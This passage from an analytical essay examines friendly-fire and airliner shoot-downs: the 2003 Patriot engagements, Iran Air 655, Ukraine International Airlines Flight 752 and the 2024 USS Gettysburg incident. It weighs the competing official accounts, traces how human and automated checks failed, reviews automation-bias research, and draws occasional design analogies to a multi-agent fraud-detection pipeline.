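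The two accounts rest on different kinds of evidence. Central Command's account drew on an official investigation, but its public summary did not explain how operators mistook a jet for a faster missile. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had ordered a review of the findings before their release, and a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that she did not know its outcome. Hawley was on an Army Research Laboratory team that in 2004 read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people around Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. He also spoke to the officer who led the Army's inquiry. But his 2017 account gives no specific source for the interference or for what the seeker did.

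It also differs from Hawley's 2007 statement that the F/A-18 was "misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile". Central Command and the Defense Science Board also said Patriot had classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. Hawley does not explain the change. The earlier phrase may have been shorthand in a paper about training and design, or new information may have emerged later.

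The weakest part of the later account is the coincidence, since a false track at a random point over central Iraq would be unlikely to lead an interceptor to a jet. Postol's mechanism would make this much less surprising. It produces a false track from an echo off a real aircraft, in the same direction from the radar, so an interceptor heading for the false track could pass close to the aircraft. Both accounts would then be partly right, because the missile track would be false but White's jet would have produced it. This explanation is speculative and would be hard to test now because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

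The check that would have caught the error depends on which explanation is right. If the computer mislabelled a real aircraft as a missile, checking the target's speed should have exposed the mistake. If the track was a ghost, it might have appeared to move at a missile's speed, and the same check would have made the crew more confident that it was a missile. In that case, they would have needed evidence from something other than a Patriot radar.

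### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. According to Hawley, the board decided that there was enough evidence at the time to stop it after the launch. Hawley calls this "an obvious example of hindsight bias" and considers the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had acted on their training, pressure from their commanders and a widespread belief that the system was reliable.

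The board had grounds for its conclusion. Patriot's "hold fire" command destroys interceptors in flight, and according to Riggs, Echo's radar clearly showed friendly aircraft in the region. If Hawley is right about the director's intentions, the launch should also have come as a surprise and given reason to stop and check.

But the missiles took less than ten seconds to reach White, according to his father. In that time the director would have had to notice the launch, reconsider a track two batteries had reported, and get the interceptors destroyed. The director believed an Iraqi missile was seconds from hitting Echo Battery, and battalion briefings before the war had predicted chemical attacks in that area. To someone who believed all this, an early launch would have seemed lucky, and aborting it would have seemed like leaving the battery to die. The evidence the board considered sufficient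 seems sufficient mainly to people who know the target was White. On the public record, Hawley's argument is the stronger one.

Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### The second jet

The other F/A-18 was still in the air. About 100 miles south of Echo, the crew of Alpha Battery saw the aircraft's symbol change from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers held off to examine the flight data more closely. The aircraft returned safely to the Kitty Hawk.

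Alpha was further to the rear and had more time. If its launchers were also on standby, waiting presumably meant leaving them on standby, which is how the safeguard was supposed to work. Riggs does not say what the officers found in the data, so it is unclear from this episode whether the track was a mislabelled jet or a ghost.

The next day Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to fire on its own. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believe the tracks were friendly aircraft. The decision was right, but the officers made it because they distrusted the screen in general, and they would have distrusted it just as much if one of the fifteen missiles had been real.

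## Human misreading and set-up errors: two airliners shot down, 1988 and 2020

In both Patriot shoot-downs, the computer reported a missile where there was none. With Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, both civilian airliners, people decided that the aircraft was a threat without any such false report from a computer. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Flight 655, misread and misreported data that their system had recorded correctly. In Tehran, if Iran's account is right, the crew that shot down Flight 752 had moved their launcher without resetting its north reference, so their screen showed the airliner coming from the wrong direction.

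### A climb reported as a descent

Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people aboard, took off from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran at 10.17 a.m. on 3 July 1988, bound for Dubai. The Vincennes was 47 nautical miles away, in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. Its Aegis system, which links the ship's radar, computers and missiles, picked up the airliner just after take-off. Seven minutes later two missiles hit it, killing everyone aboard.

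Aegis taped its own data and most of the buttons its operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. The results are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), and the two versions conflict on the points that made the aircraft look dangerous:

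| Local time | Aegis tapes | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 10.20 | Only a Mode 3 IFF reply, which airliners give | A supervisor reported a military Mode 2 reply and an F-14 fighter |
| 10.22, 20 miles away | About 10,000 feet and climbing | A missile operator recalled a descent |
| 10.23, 15 miles away | About 11,000 feet and climbing | An air controller recalled 7,700 feet |
| 10.24, missile launch | Almost 13,000 feet, climbing, 385 knots | The supervisor recalled 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

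Some of the recalled figures are probably misremembered. The airliner fell through 7,800 feet about 33 seconds after the first missile hit, and Fogarty thought one controller's figure came from this.

The crew's radio warnings to the aircraft were recorded, so they are better evidence of what the crew could see. The warnings gave its height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which matched the tapes. So some of the crew were reporting a climb. Then, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer in the same room, known as the tactical information coordinator, began reporting over an internal circuit that it was descending. That circuit is not on the inquiry's list of recorded circuits, so the only evidence of these reports is testimony. The inquiry estimated that Captain Will Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

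### How "F-14" became the answer

The aircraft was under suspicion before anyone had looked at it closely. Ships in the Gulf had orders to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and the aircraft had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which was both a civilian airport and a military airfield.

The F-14 label came from an IFF query aimed at the wrong place. A supervisor selected Flight 655 on the screen as it left the runway and used a separate device to read its IFF. That device accepted replies from only one area at a time, which the operator had to move by hand. For almost 90 seconds the area stayed over the airport while the airliner flew on. A Mode 2 reply arrived with the code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal carried unusually far in that morning's atmospheric conditions. Aegis itself matched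 IFF replies to tracks, and it never recorded a Mode 2 reply from the airliner.

Several of the crew also thought they had heard the ship's signals intelligence team report an F-14. The team denied it. Fogarty thought the team probably had raised the first alert, but said it made little difference because the others believed it had. It seemed to them that two sources agreed. An operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain. Those screens could show a track's label, course and speed, but not its current height.

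The label stayed in place despite two chances to drop it. After the Mode 2 report, the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode 3. Another officer jumped up and told Rogers that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

By then, almost anything the aircraft did was compatible with an attack. It emitted no detectable radar signals, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. It was inside a civil airway 20 miles wide, but three or four miles from the centreline, and Rogers was used to airliners that kept to the middle. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later argued that an attacker might well use a civil airway and a Mode 3 code as camouflage. He was right, but if normal airline behaviour counts as possible camouflage, an airliner has very few ways to show that it is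 harmless, such as answering the radio or turning away.

The pilots' silence on the radio was weak evidence of hostility too, much like a missing IFF reply. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military distress frequency, which commercial aircraft would not answer, according to the Navy's own briefing for arriving ships. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that also investigated, found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*. ICAO also found that the Vincennes could not hear the airliner talk to air traffic control.

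Still, the crew had some reason to expect a fighter. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas the week before, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July holiday weekend. Over the whole day, an airliner was far more likely than an F-14, since the airport had ten civilian departures scheduled and had been sending up about one F-14 patrol a day, but Flight 655 was the only one of the ten due out before noon. It was scheduled for 9.50 and left at 10.17, and on each of the previous two days the F-14 patrol had begun at 10.30. Someone who checked only the time could reasonably have mistaken the airliner for a fighter, but the timing does not explain a report that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing.

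### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would be expected to dive. On this view the label came first and produced the descent. (General George Crist, the head of Central Command, suggested that the Navy test how stress affects such crews, which it went on to do.)

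Fogarty also raised a simpler possibility, that listeners could have mistaken falling distance for falling height. The distance to an approaching aircraft falls with every report, so this could have happened if the coordinator called out only distances or swapped the distance and height figures on the console.

A third explanation is that the crew confused two aircraft because a track number was reused. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. USS Sides, an American frigate nearby, was tracking it as 4131, and the Vincennes adopted 4131 when the ships' computers shared data over a radio link. About three minutes later, a British warship's system used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School article written more than five years after the shoot-down, examined whether the crew had mixed up the two aircraft's numbers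 and so reported the height of the wrong aircraft.

The tapes give this idea some support. An operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds, when its recorded speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew later reported for the "F-14". But 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, at about the time the coordinator's disputed reports began or a little before. Fogarty had concluded that no "track crossover" occurred because no two objects had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out an operator looking up the old number. The theory explains the wrong speed better than it explains the repeated reports of a descent.

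Whatever caused the error, the senior officer who advised Rogers about aircraft could have caught it by glancing at a console that showed the correct height. The officer passed on the reports without looking, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached it independently. If they had all been listening to the same voice, their agreement was not further evidence that the belief was correct.

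The reviewers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since Rogers was fighting a gun battle, an unidentified aircraft was closing fast and he had under five minutes to decide. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source.

Rogers's conduct gives some support to Crist and Fogarty. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He was apparently still weighing the evidence, so a correct report that the aircraft was climbing steadily could have affected his decision.

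The error then went up the chain of command. The Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14, and later that day repeated the false claims about the aircraft's height, speed and descent in a written message. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been at 7,500 feet and descending, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. Fogarty cleared the crew of negligence. Crist had censured one officer, but the Secretary of Defense told him to withdraw the censure, according to a copy of the file hosted by the U.S. Department of Defense.

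### The view from USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. Its crew saw a Mode 3 code and a steady climb. Two of them recognised it as a regular Iranian airline flight and remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

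The ship's captain, Commander David Carlson, decided for different reasons that the aircraft was no threat. It was not going to pass close to the Sides and gave off no radar signals. He also considered what an F-14 could do to a ship and how earlier flights had behaved. Seeing the aircraft at 11,000 feet, he turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. Carlson did not learn until minutes after the shoot-down that the ship's specialists had correctly identified the airliner's transponder code, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*.

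The Sides is the nearest thing to a control group in any of these cases. It had similar data on the aircraft and heard the Vincennes call it an F-14 over the radio, yet some of its crew correctly identified it as an airliner. Conditions were easier on the Sides, which was not in a gun battle and saw the aircraft flying across its path rather than towards it. Carlson's judgement that the aircraft was no threat to his ship would not have helped the Vincennes, because an F-14 could still have attacked another ship. The crew's identification would have been useful, but it did not reach the captain. The inquiry's timeline includes no message from the Sides questioning the F-14 label.

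Carlson later blamed the attitude aboard the Vincennes, writing in an article that restraint "was not her long suit" (reported in the Los Angeles Times, *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*). An aggressive crew would be quicker to believe it was under attack, which could have contributed to the misreading. This explanation fits less well with Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles.

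### A launcher with the wrong north

Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off from Tehran's Imam Khomeini International Airport at 6.12 a.m. on 8 January 2020. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American forces, and its air-defence units were expecting a counter-attack. Within three minutes of take-off, a mobile unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired the first of two missiles at the airliner. All 176 people aboard died.

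Iran's civil aviation authority traced the error to the unit's set-up. In its *Factual Report* of 2020, investigators wrote that the crew had moved the unit, which changed the way it faced, and had then failed to follow the procedure for aligning it with north. This put every direction it displayed out by 107 degrees. (The final report of 2021 gives 105.)

A radar on a vehicle measures an object's direction relative to the vehicle. To get a compass direction, the system has to add the vehicle's own heading:

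displayed direction = direction relative to the vehicle + stored heading

If the vehicle turns but its stored heading doesn't change, every object on the screen is rotated by the angle of the turn. Distances, speeds and heights remain correct, so the display may still look normal.

Binnie reported in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that a map published by the Iranian authority puts the airliner's false heading on the screen at 56 degrees, or north-east. Subtracting the 107-degree misalignment gives its real heading of 309 degrees, or roughly north-west.

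The airport was south-east of the unit, but the airliner would have seemed to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, according to Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). The rotation therefore hid the fact that the aircraft had just left an airport, one of the best signs that it was harmless. It also made the aircraft fit the attack that everyone expected.

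The operator could not have found the fault by checking again, because the next reading would have contained the same error. A fraud pipeline could have the same problem if someone set the monitoring agent's time zone eight hours out. Ordinary afternoon shopping would then look like a run of purchases in the middle of the night. The labelling agent would find this pattern in every transaction it checked, but that would not be evidence of fraud, because every timestamp would have the same error.

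Iran's rules required the operator to report a target to a coordination centre and get approval before firing. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran Military Shot Down Plane After Chain of Errors* quotes the Iranian finding that the operator classed the target as a threat and fired at 6:14:41 without receiving a response, against procedure. The airliner had done nothing unusual, and its transponder was working.

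The operator had the wrong direction for the airliner and got no reply from the centre, which could probably have corrected the mistake. FlightGlobal reported that the military had the airliner's flight plan and that the centre was receiving civil radar data.

### What Canada disputes

Canada was not a neutral reviewer, because it lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents on Flight 752 and its government was seeking reparations from Iran. That makes it more telling that its forensic team accepted much of Iran's account of events. The team judged that the missile unit was likely misaligned, found no evidence of a planned attack, and had no information contradicting the claim that the operator fired without approval. It relied partly on classified intelligence that outsiders can't check.

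It objected mainly to Iran's focus on one operator. According to Iran, the crew moved the unit at 4.54 a.m. and kept it on standby until 6.07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, calls this claim "unsubstantiated and questionable". The team thought the unit had probably been operating since it arrived, given the state of alert.

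The chance of catching the error depended on whether the radar was on during those 73 minutes. Four other airliners left the same airport between the move and Flight 752's departure, on similar paths. If the radar was on, each should have appeared on the wrong side of the unit, and the operator should have reported it to the centre for identification. The centre would then have had four chances to notice that the unit's directions did not match its own. If the radar was off, as standby might have required, Flight 752 could have been the first departure the operator saw after the move. The Iranian version, for which Iran published no supporting records, makes the error much harder to catch and so reflects better on the commanders.

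Canada also rejected the claim that the unit's communications had been jammed. Iranian officers had suggested that the system was overloaded, which the Canadian team found plausible. An overload would be a particular problem for a safeguard that relies on units asking for approval, because it is most likely when many units need approval at once.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) called the Iranian scenario plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. Iran's final report does not explain how the misalignment happened, what training the operator had or why the call to the centre failed. Iran's investigators said military activities were outside the scope of a civil accident investigation. The misalignment is the best available explanation, but it rests largely on the account of the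 state that fired the missiles.

### Would more human control have helped?

On the Vincennes, people already controlled nearly every step. They supplied the F-14 label, reported the height aloud and decided to fire. After Rogers turned the firing key, another officer had to select the missile and an operator had to authorise the launch. The first missile left 17 seconds after he turned the key. These steps made sure the crew wanted to fire, but none required anyone to check whether the aircraft was a fighter.

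Rogers would have done better to rely more on Aegis, which had the correct height and IFF code throughout. Crowe recommended that the captain's large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But Aegis could not tell an Airbus from an F-14, and Crowe stressed that this remained a matter for human judgement. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the picture just before firing. That would add a form of human control in which a second person checks the data instead of simply trusting the first.

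In Tehran, relying on the machine would have made things worse, because the unit's directions were wrong and the crew's screen did not show the correct ones. The case for human control is stronger here, because a person at the coordination centre, with a flight plan and a different radar, would have had a good chance of recognising the airliner. Iran's rules already required that person's approval, but nothing physically prevented the operator from firing without it.

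A lock that kept the missiles in their launcher until the centre released them would probably have saved Flight 752. It would also have left the unit unable to fire if an American attack had cut its communications, which was a reasonable fear that morning. Closing the airspace over Tehran would have been safer, and the Iranian authorities had hours to do it. If they had closed it when they put their missile crews on alert, Flight 752 would have stayed on the ground.

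## Shared information and the order to stop: USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two U.S. Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, the centre of the cruiser's own strike group. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed the other. The Gettysburg, an Aegis ship like the Vincennes, shared radio circuits with people who knew what it was shooting at, whereas the crew that shot down Flight 752 could not reach the people who might have recognised the airliner.

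The Navy released its command investigation on 4 December 2025. Seck writes that the 152-page report found the incident entirely avoidable. It is the most heavily redacted of the four reports the Navy published that day, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

### From the first strike to the second missile

Seck puts the two launches between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. Zulu time (GMT) on 21 December. Yemen is three hours ahead, so it was about 2.25 a.m. on the 22nd there. That agrees with the "early morning hours" in a Central Command statement that Fabey quotes in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts the first missile's approach shortly before 2 a.m. local time, which is hard to reconcile with either.

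The following sequence combines Seck's account, TWZ's account and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Times are local, converted on the assumption that all of Seck's are Zulu.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8 p.m. | The strike group launches its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 9 p.m. to just after midnight | Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, is down |
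| During the night | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders switch some strike jets to air defence |
| Shortly before 2.25 a.m. | The jets return while the Gettysburg changes its watch and lands its helicopter |
| 2.25 a.m. | The crew takes "unknown" contacts for cruise missiles and fires. A legal officer sees friendly tracks, and a voice circuit carries the words "Stop shooting at us" |
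| By 2.26 a.m. | The Gettysburg has fired at the second jet |
| Almost 2.30 a.m. | Until now, the strike group's battle watch captain has given no order to stop |

The lost jet was a tanker that had just refuelled the other one. Its crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone they had been looking for, but then the missile turned towards them. They ejected about three seconds before it hit, according to a source cited in The Maritime Executive's *Report USS Gettysburg nearly shot down a second friendly fighter jet*. The crew of the jet behind saw the explosion and then a missile heading for their own aircraft. The pilot lit the afterburners and delayed ejecting, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind.

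It isn't certain why the second missile missed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it deactivated before impact, and the Navy initially looked into whether its guidance had been shut off. The aircrew saw its motor burn out and the missile explode in the water, which makes it seem more likely that it ran out of energy. If somebody aboard the Gettysburg did disable it, that was the only successful intervention that night mentioned in public accounts.

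The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. Neither the Navy's summary nor the press accounts explain why. The crew may have heard the radio calls, received a good IFF reply or not yet reached the point of firing. If either of the first two explanations is right, a check on board was still working after the second launch, before the battle watch captain had ordered anything.

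### Broken equipment and a watch that did not know

The Gettysburg had several ways to recognise a returning jet, and nearly all of them were in poor shape:

- **IFF** had been failing on and off for weeks. Operators told investigators of stale replies, replies that did not match up with tracks, and replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode, that never appeared on the display.
- **Link 16** normally carries each jet's own report of its identity and position. It had come back after the long outage, but its performance was "noticeably degraded".
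- **The ship's main radar** was running with reduced coverage until shortly before the launches, because the helicopter was landing.
- **The E-2D Hawkeye**, a radar aircraft that watches the airspace from above, had a radar fault.

The crew could have allowed for these problems if they had known about them, but the sailors who had just come on watch did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times. TWZ adds that reports of the failures had not gone properly up the chain of command. The new watch therefore interpreted the lack of an IFF reply from the jets as if the equipment worked.

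To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that a working IFF system fails to get an answer from one friendly aircraft in 50, that a faulty one fails with one in two, and that a missile never answers. Silence then multiplies the odds that a contact is a missile by 50 if the system is working, but only by 2 if it is faulty. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who hasn't heard about the fault will overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of 25.

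The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. This belief may have mattered even more than the IFF fault, because it left them no innocent explanation for an unknown contact. The threat was also real, since the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to a U.S. official in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, and there were reports of more drones in the air.

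An AI agent can make the same mistake with a broken lookup. Suppose the fraud pipeline's labelling agent checks with a phone company whether a new handset belongs to the customer, and the lookup service is down but returns "no match" instead of an error. The agent will count the outage as evidence of fraud, and the closing agent will receive only the label.

In February 2025, nine months before the Navy's report, Station HYPO published a more detailed technical account, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. It relies on unnamed people who knew parts of the case. According to Eyer, a fault in the Gettysburg's Aegis software delayed Mode 5 replies, the jets' Link 16 position reports, and identifications made from an aircraft's radar emissions. The Navy had delivered the software without telling the ship about the fault.

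The later report supports part of this. A passage that TWZ quotes lists IFF and the Link 16 position reports among the ship's deficiencies. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The press accounts of the report don't mention the third kind of message.

Eyer also describes a lock that should have prevented the launch. Before any missile leaves the ship, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query, and it will not fire at a target that gives the right reply. But the lock engages only when a reply arrives, so if the software held up the replies, the same fault could both make a friendly jet "unknown" and keep the lock from engaging. A lock that blocked firing until another source confirmed the target as hostile would not have had this weakness, though relying on it against a cruise missile would have been dangerous.

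In Eyer's account, one operator did get a good Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. The ship then shut down part of its radar coverage, and when it detected the jet again, somebody labelled it a hostile missile. The ship had apparently lost the earlier, correct identification when it lost the track.

### Seven days out of 45

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention any of this equipment. It attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but later in the same article it describes two. Perhaps the Navy meant that the missiles and launchers worked as designed, but faulty IFF seems likely to have contributed.

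The organisational causes help explain why the technical causes did so much harm. The Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. It arrived in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the strikes. The Navy was short of refuelling ships, so it had cut the joint exercise planned before the deployment from ten days to two. A strike group official told investigators that they would have liked more time to find out what did not work and "try something else".

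The cruiser also took no part in planning the strikes. According to the report, members of its watch team did not understand the timing of the operation or the plan for the jets' return. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing, but not every unit received it. When commanders switched strike jets to air defence, the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was "surprised" and called his superiors to object.

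If the Gettysburg's watch team had known that two jets were still due back, and roughly when and from where, it could have identified them by comparing unknown contacts with the schedule, without relying on IFF or Link 16. Instead, the team believed that all the aircraft had already returned.

### Who knew and who could stop it

The investigation found that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes it. That is true of the group as a whole. But the people who had the information were mostly not the ones who could stop the firing:

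| Who | What they knew | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Jet crews | They were friendly and under fire | Call on the radio, evade or eject |
| Someone aboard the carrier, according to Eyer | The jet was friendly | Say so on the air defence circuit |
| Strike group's legal officer | Friendly tracks had appeared where the picture had shown a missile | Presumably only alert others |
| Battle watch captain | An engagement was under way, and soon that it might be friendly fire | Order the Gettysburg to stop |
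| Strike group's admiral | Unclear from the public accounts | Overrule any subordinate |
| Gettysburg's captain | Unknown contacts that the crew took for missiles | Fire or hold fire |

The strike group used what the Navy calls command by negation. The Gettysburg could act without asking permission, while the admiral, or the battle watch captain on the admiral's behalf, followed events and could veto any action. People aboard the Gettysburg fired its weapons, but to those supervising from the strike group, the cruiser was like a Patriot battery in automatic mode, because it could fire unless they stopped it.

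According to the investigation, the battle watch captain did not "break engage, hold fire, or cease fire for almost five minutes" after the first report of the engagement. Seck writes that word of possible friendly fire was spreading during that time. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigation and TWZ can both be right if the calls came from people without the authority to give the order. The second jet's crew, for example, made several mayday calls, according to a Business Insider report reposted by Ubiratã Online.

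The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order after two or three minutes would have come too late for either jet. The report nevertheless found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That was demanding, because someone had to grasp what had happened, tell the admiral and get an order to the cruiser, all in about a minute. It was still far more realistic than expecting the tactical director in 2003 to abort two interceptors in under ten seconds. The delay beyond the first minute mattered mainly because of the third aircraft, which no order from above protected, as far as the public record shows.

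The press accounts don't explain why the battle watch captain waited. A plausible reason is fear of stopping a defence against a real attack. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the group had been fighting off missiles and drones for several hours, and that there was some confusion about whether the attack was over. If the contact had been a cruise missile, a mistaken cease-fire could have let it through to the carrier. But some of the available orders were narrow, such as breaking off a single engagement, which would have spared that target and left the ships free to shoot at everything else.

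The rules also required much less evidence for firing than people seem to have wanted for stopping. Eyer writes that the group was at its highest air-warning level, which required ships to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". The Gettysburg could therefore fire on an aircraft because it lacked proof that the aircraft was friendly. A plea on the radio and friendly tracks on a screen were better evidence than that lack of proof, and they should have been enough to justify a pause.

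### Forceful backup

Forceful backup is the Navy's term for juniors challenging a senior's error and persisting until the senior deals with it. According to the investigation, the lack of it was the main reason nobody used the available information. Eyer gives two examples. The person on the carrier who announced that the jet was friendly was not persistent or loud enough to get through "the noise in those final moments". On the Gettysburg, an operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the software. If the operator had also spoken up, the captain might have heard in time.

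More insistence could well have saved the jet, but people can only challenge a decision they know about. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the missile overhead told investigators there was no warning before the shot. If the Gettysburg had first announced its target's position on a shared circuit, the carrier's crew could have compared it with the positions of the jets they were about to land. This check would take seconds, which a ship may not have against a real cruise missile.

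The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", which is quick to say and hard to mistake for ordinary chatter. But Seck writes that commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

A fraud pipeline would need something similar. A customer whose account is about to be closed may well call the company to say that the payments were genuine. If the support agent that takes the call can only add a note to the file, the closing agent may close the account anyway. Letting the support agent pause the closure would fix that, but it would also let real thieves delay it. The damage would be limited if the pause were short and expired unless somebody confirmed it.

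### The judgement on the captain

The investigation put most of the blame on Hodges, though its public version does not name him. It called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given the "totality of information available" to him. It also found that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment problems and his crew's lack of proficiency.

In mitigation, the same report says that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him. He had "low situational awareness" and his team "was unable to help him regain it". This makes the reference to the totality of information rather harsh, because much of the information available somewhere in the strike group or the ship's computers never reached him. The stronger charge is that he was responsible for knowing the state of his own ship's IFF and for making sure a new watch knew it too.

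Breaking Defense reports that the investigators found fault throughout the chain of command, including too much faith in the accuracy of the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the report, wrote that "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. Eyer had warned months earlier that the Navy tends to pick a "sacrificial captain" and leave the wider problems alone. Wikoff's admission and the findings about the admiral suggest that this inquiry did more than blame the captain.

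Hodges handed over command at sea on 30 January 2025, at the end of his tour, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). The Navy says it took "accountability actions" but won't disclose them. Some of the aircrew's accounts had reached social media before the report came out. Investigators found that the crew were upset because nobody seemed to be held accountable and nothing was being done to prevent a repeat.

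### What the Navy changed

A senior officer told reporters that by December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The work covered the software that caused the IFF problem, which also affected other ships. Another officer said the Navy had introduced 15 training initiatives. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to add lessons from such mishaps to future training. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of commands.

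Better software should make it less likely that a returning jet shows up as "unknown", but it would not have made the battle watch captain act sooner. In their published remarks, the officers do not say whether the training covers the captain's delay, or whether anyone besides the admiral's staff and the firing ship can now halt an engagement.

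## Operators' trust in the machine and lack of time

Investigators blamed misplaced trust in the equipment for both Patriot shoot-downs and, in part, for the one by the Gettysburg. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it in experiments since the 1990s. Those experiments help show whether the crews were unusually careless or made mistakes that most people would make with the same equipment. Lack of time is a separate problem, because a crew that trusts its machine no more than it should can still lack the time to check it.

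### Missed problems and bad advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite better evidence. Firing at a friendly jet because the screen shows a missile is an error of commission if the crew could have found out that the screen was wrong. The Tornado's airmen may have come close to an error of omission when they flew home with a failed IFF and no cockpit warning, but this counts as automation bias only if something else could have alerted them.

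The best-known experiment appears in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

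Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that alerted them to these events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

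The aid did not report six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have found the errors by checking the map or gauges. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

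The aid still improved the students' overall score. Subtracting the published averages from one another shows where they gained and lost:

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
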